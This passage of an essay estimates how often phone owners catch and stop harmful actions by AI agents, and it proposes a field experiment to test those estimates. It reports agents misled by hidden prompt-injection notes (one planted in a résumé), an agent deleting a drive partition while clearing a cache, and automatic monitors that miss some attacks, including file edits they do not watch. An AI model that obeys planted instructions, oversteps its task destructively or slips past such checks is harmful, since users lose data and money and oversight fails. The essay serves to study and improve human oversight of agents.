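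People can also notice an indicator without understanding it. Most of the 52-point gap disappears if we count only people who realised that the webcam was recording. With the device always in view, the second experiment's rates then give 15% for the light (0.3 × 0.378 + 0.7 × 0.054) and 20% for the symbol (0.3 × 0.25 + 0.7 × 0.182).

Even 17% may be too high for a phone agent's chip. If the chip did no better than the 5% for Android's dot, and owners could see their phones only while using them, the estimate would be 0.3 × 0.05 = 1.5%.

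### Estimate 2: an expected session goes wrong

The more common case is probably a session the owner started, in which the agent does something harmful. The six steps from looking at the phone to pressing stop reduce to three factors. The owner must be watching the agent's actions when it goes wrong, recognise the problem, and press stop in time. Multiplying the three gives the chance of a successful stop:

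0.3 × 0.39 × 0.8 = 9%

The 0.3 for watching is an assumption. It is consistent with Chang and colleagues' study if every task switch counted there was a switch to the agent, in which case participants spent between 22% and 36% of each session looking at the agent. If half were switches back to the arithmetic, the range is 11% to 18%.

The 0.39 for recognising comes from Dissanayake and colleagues, whose participants resolved 39% of silent defects in code. It applies only loosely to phones. The participants had unlimited time, so the figure is too high for a glance at a moving screen, but they were checking code, which is harder than checking a grocery list.

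The 0.8 for pressing in time is an assumption with no study behind it.

*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) provides a pessimistic estimate of how often users recognise an attack. The study gave 303 people ordinary tasks to do with an AI agent that an attacker had compromised. In one task, participants chose the best job candidate with help from an agent that had read a hidden note in a résumé. Only 8.6% noticed anything wrong, and 2.7% correctly identified the attack, although 75.3% had felt confident that they could notice AI risks.

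Tang and colleagues found that 70% of people noticed and corrected an obvious mismatch, such as an extra item in the shopping cart. This figure is optimistic for phone agents, because the participants were doing the shopping themselves and were already looking at the cart.

| Factor | Low case | Middle case | High case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching | 0.11 (borrowed, Chang and colleagues) | 0.30 (assumed) | 0.60 (assumed) |
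| Recognising | 0.086 (borrowed, Li and colleagues) | 0.39 (borrowed, Dissanayake and colleagues) | 0.70 (borrowed, Tang and colleagues) |
| Pressing in time | 0.50 (assumed) | 0.80 (assumed) | 0.95 (assumed) |
| Successful stop | 0.5% | 9% | 40% |

The low case is something like a hidden attack during a background task that ends in a message the owner can't unsend. The high case is an obviously wrong item added to a cart while the owner is mostly watching the screen. The range is so wide that 9% is better read as "probably well under half" than as a forecast.

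Watching has the most room to improve. With the other rates held at their middle-case values, a user who watched all the time would stop 31% of harmful actions, compared with 24% for one who recognised every problem they saw and 12% for one who always pressed stop in time. A larger or faster stop button could therefore add at most three percentage points on its own.

Recognising is the most uncertain of the three. With the other two at their middle values, moving it from its low value to its high one raises the result from 2% to 17%. Doing the same with watching raises the result from 3% to 19%, a smaller proportional increase.

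The formula's estimate is also too low for mistakes that stay visible, such as a wrong item in a cart, because the owner has several chances to see them. Chang and colleagues' participants switched tasks about a dozen times in eight minutes, so most would probably have looked at least once during a mistake that stayed visible for two or three minutes. The value for watching could then be close to 1, which would raise the estimate towards 31%.

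### Why phone users might do better

A phone agent can be hard to miss when it works in the foreground. *Turing Test on Screen* (2026) describes how ByteDance's Doubao assistant visibly takes over the screen of the Nubia M153 phone, opening windows and simulating clicks. An owner holding the phone can't do much else with it while that happens. The takeover is a far stronger signal than a webcam light, and it shows what the agent is doing.

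Phone owners also have their own money at stake, while laboratory participants lost only points or nothing. One of Tang and colleagues' participants refused to let an agent shop "because it's my money", and others wanted to make financial decisions themselves. People this protective would probably watch a purchase more closely than Anthropic's testers read commands. Phone owners also know their own address and friends, so they can judge many phone tasks without expertise.

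Stopping is easy too, at a tap or two. But this affects only the factor with the least room to improve.

### Why they might do worse

Many phone agents won't occupy the screen. Google's already works in a virtual window, and *AOHP* (2026) presents an open-source phone system in which agents run on virtual displays without interrupting the app the owner is using. *Calm Agent* (Jin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents should work this way, since a task may last minutes or hours while the user attends to it for seconds. The status marker in its desktop prototype fades to semi-transparent after three seconds without interaction. That makes sense if the aim is to protect the user's attention, but users already tend to miss passive signs, and fading makes this one harder to notice.

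Daily use involves repetition that the one-session studies did not test. The catch rate in the app-store experiment fell within three weeks, and a phone owner may run an agent every day for months before anything serious goes wrong.

Problems may also become rarer. Trajectory Labs, a testing company commissioned by Anthropic, tried 720 hidden-instruction attacks on three of Anthropic's newest models running with auto mode, and none succeeded. The attacks had been optimised against an older model, so others may still work. But if agents keep getting harder to mislead, owners will have less reason to check.

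That could be a good trade. If agents made a tenth as many harmful mistakes and owners responded by never checking, the catch rate would fall from 9% to zero. For every 100 mistakes the old agent made, 91 got through. The new agent would make 10, and all of them would get through, which is still only about a ninth as many.

Agents also sometimes act too fast for the owner to press stop in time, and pressing it doesn't always work. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) examined 695 reported failures between people and agents. In 60 of them, people had no time to intervene, and in 42, somebody tried to stop the agent or take over and failed. In one case, Google's Antigravity agent deleted an entire drive partition while clearing a project's cache, and most of the data could not be recovered. Reported failures are not a random sample, so these shares don't carry over to ordinary phone use.

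The true figure probably varies by task. The middle estimate of 9% looks too low for a short purchase on a screen the owner is watching, and too high for a long errand the agent runs in the background.

### Three conclusions people draw

Researchers and companies have drawn three different lessons from this kind of evidence: to redesign the signals, to ask the user rarely and at the moments that matter, or to rely on automatic checks.

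**Better signal design** has produced some of the largest effects in this field. Examples include the red webcam symbol, the pop-up that named the app using the camera, and the changing colours and summaries that Chang and colleagues tested. Li and colleagues conclude that a good warning interrupts the user and takes little effort to check. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests adding deliberate friction, for example by having users record their own decision before they see the agent's recommendation.

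Most of these results come from a single session, but phone owners would see the signal for years. A stronger signal also improves people's attention more than their judgment. Li and colleagues found that security warnings often increased people's trust in the agent, perhaps because a system that displays warnings looks well guarded. A signal that interrupts every session will annoy people who use an agent to save effort.

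**Agents should ask for approval rarely.** Because the agent waits at an approval prompt, the factors for watching and pressing in time both become roughly 1, and the middle estimate rises from 9% to 39%. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends logging low-risk steps and checking them afterwards, and requiring a preview or approval for high-impact ones. It also recommends preferring actions the user can undo, such as saving a draft instead of sending a message.

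Users seem to like being consulted during a task. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), 48 people tried both confirming an agent's work partway through a task and confirming it only at the end. Confirming partway cut completion time by 13.54%, and 81% preferred it. The study measured time and preference, so it is weak evidence on safety. Tang and colleagues' participants also wanted agents to handle the procedure and leave important decisions to them.

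But fewer prompts did not make people more careful in the everyday assistant study, and Anthropic's testers caught far less than 39% even though the prompt stopped the agent. Someone also has to decide which moments matter. A list of high-impact actions would include payments, but an attacker could use an unlisted step, such as changing the saved address a day before the payment.

**Phone agents should rely on automatic checks.** Software doesn't get bored, and in Anthropic's comparison it blocked far more of the dangerous commands than people did. Testing by the AI safety company Apollo Research has also helped improve the automatic check. Apollo planted synthetic attacks in real coding sessions, and the check's miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps,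 which extends auto mode to people who don't write code.

There is also a moral argument for this approach. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but have no real power to do so. A phone owner with a 9% chance of stopping a harmful action is close to that position, and a company would be wrong to blame the owner afterwards for not pressing the stop button.

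However, an independent test by Ji and colleagues found that auto mode missed far more on ambiguous requests than Anthropic had reported, partly because it did not monitor file edits. Phone tasks may also be harder to check than commands. Software can detect that a payment is going to a new recipient, but only the owner knows whether that recipient is legitimate. If the check asks the owner, it becomes an approval prompt. Similarly, Claude Code can go back to asking for manual approval after auto mode blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session.

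The three approaches can work together, but their combined gain is smaller than the sum of their separate gains. If a check stopped 89% of harmful actions, as in Anthropic's test, and the owner independently stopped 9% of the rest, the total would be 90%. The owner contributes more on problems the check can't detect, which are mostly mistakes about what the owner wanted. It therefore seems sensible to let software look for attacks and to reserve the owner's attention for checking the recipient, the amount and the address.

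### A field experiment that would test the estimates

No published study seems to have measured how often phone owners notice an agent's indicator or stop an agent in time. *Task-State Governance* (2026) comes fairly close. Its 37 participants supervised a screen-operating agent in two ways, through conversation and through a console with checkpoints they could return to. They rated their ability to stop and redirect the agent at 5.68 with the console and 4.43 without it. Eleven people rolled the agent back when they had the console, compared with two when they didn't. These results suggest that people will use such controls, but the everyday assistant study found that feeling in control is a poor guide to whether people catch mistakes.

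Jin and colleagues also describe AgentLens, a phone-agent interface that works in the background and places overlays on the screen when it needs the user. The design addresses how an agent should ask for help, but not what happens when it makes a mistake and doesn't ask.

A phone maker could fill the gap in about three months. It could have 2,100 volunteers use an agent on their own phones three times a week for 12 weeks, for their own shopping and messages. In each person's 36 sessions, it would plant one mistake, such as a wrong delivery address or an item they didn't request. That base rate of just under 3% is low for an experiment but probably still higher than in ordinary use.

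The mistake has to look real but harm no one. In the planted session, the agent would work in a copy of the shop's checkout page, so the wrong order would never reach the shop. The researchers would explain the simulation within minutes and place the correct order. Participants would agree beforehand to occasional simulated events, without learning what they were or when to expect them. Knowing that some events would be simulated might make participants slightly more alert than usual.

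The study would randomly split participants into three equal groups. One would have no activity indicator, one would have a plain chip, and one would have the same chip with a few words about the current step, such as "Delivering to 14 Elm Street". All three groups would have the same stop control. A random half of each group would encounter the mistake in the third session, and the other half in the 33rd.

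That makes six groups of 350. If the true catch rate is 9%, the estimate from a group of that size would be accurate to within about three percentage points, and the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 9% and 16%.

Some people will give up on the agent before the 33rd session, and those who stay may be more trusting. The fair comparison is therefore between the late group and the early-group members who also stayed that long. This comparison isn't perfect, because an early mistake could itself make people quit.

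The phone would record whether the screen was on, whether the agent's view was open, and when the owner pressed stop. After the planted session and a few ordinary ones, it would ask whether anything had gone wrong. Together these give each factor separately:

- Watching is the share of planted mistakes that happened while the agent's view was open.
- Recognising is the share of those mistakes that the owner stopped or reported.
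- Pressing in time is the share of recognised mistakes that the owner stopped before the agent's final tap.

An open view is only a proxy for looking, since the phone could be lying on a table. The researchers should also count corrections that owners make without pressing stop. They should count stops in sessions where nothing was wrong too, because otherwise a nervous user who halts every order would appear to supervise perfectly. The experiment needs to measure what Dissanayake and colleagues call effective oversight, their third category, which means that the person found the problem and dealt with it. Asking people how well they had supervised would measure only perceived oversight.

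Unexpected activity needs a separate test, because a strange session could make people more watchful. With another 400 volunteers, the agent could open the calculator for a minute at a random waking hour. Half the phones would show a chip and half a large blinking symbol. Each phone's light and proximity sensors would indicate fairly well whether it was in a pocket. If the webcam rates hold for phones, at most 17% of owners would notice the chip, and between 28% and 69% would notice the symbol, depending on where they keep their phones.

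A catch rate above 40% in the expected sessions would mean that owners supervise much better than these studies suggest, and that the studies are a poor guide to phones. If the groups with and without a chip caught equally many mistakes, the chip would be informing people but not protecting them. If most missed mistakes happened while the agent's view was open, designers should improve what the view displays instead of trying to attract more glances.
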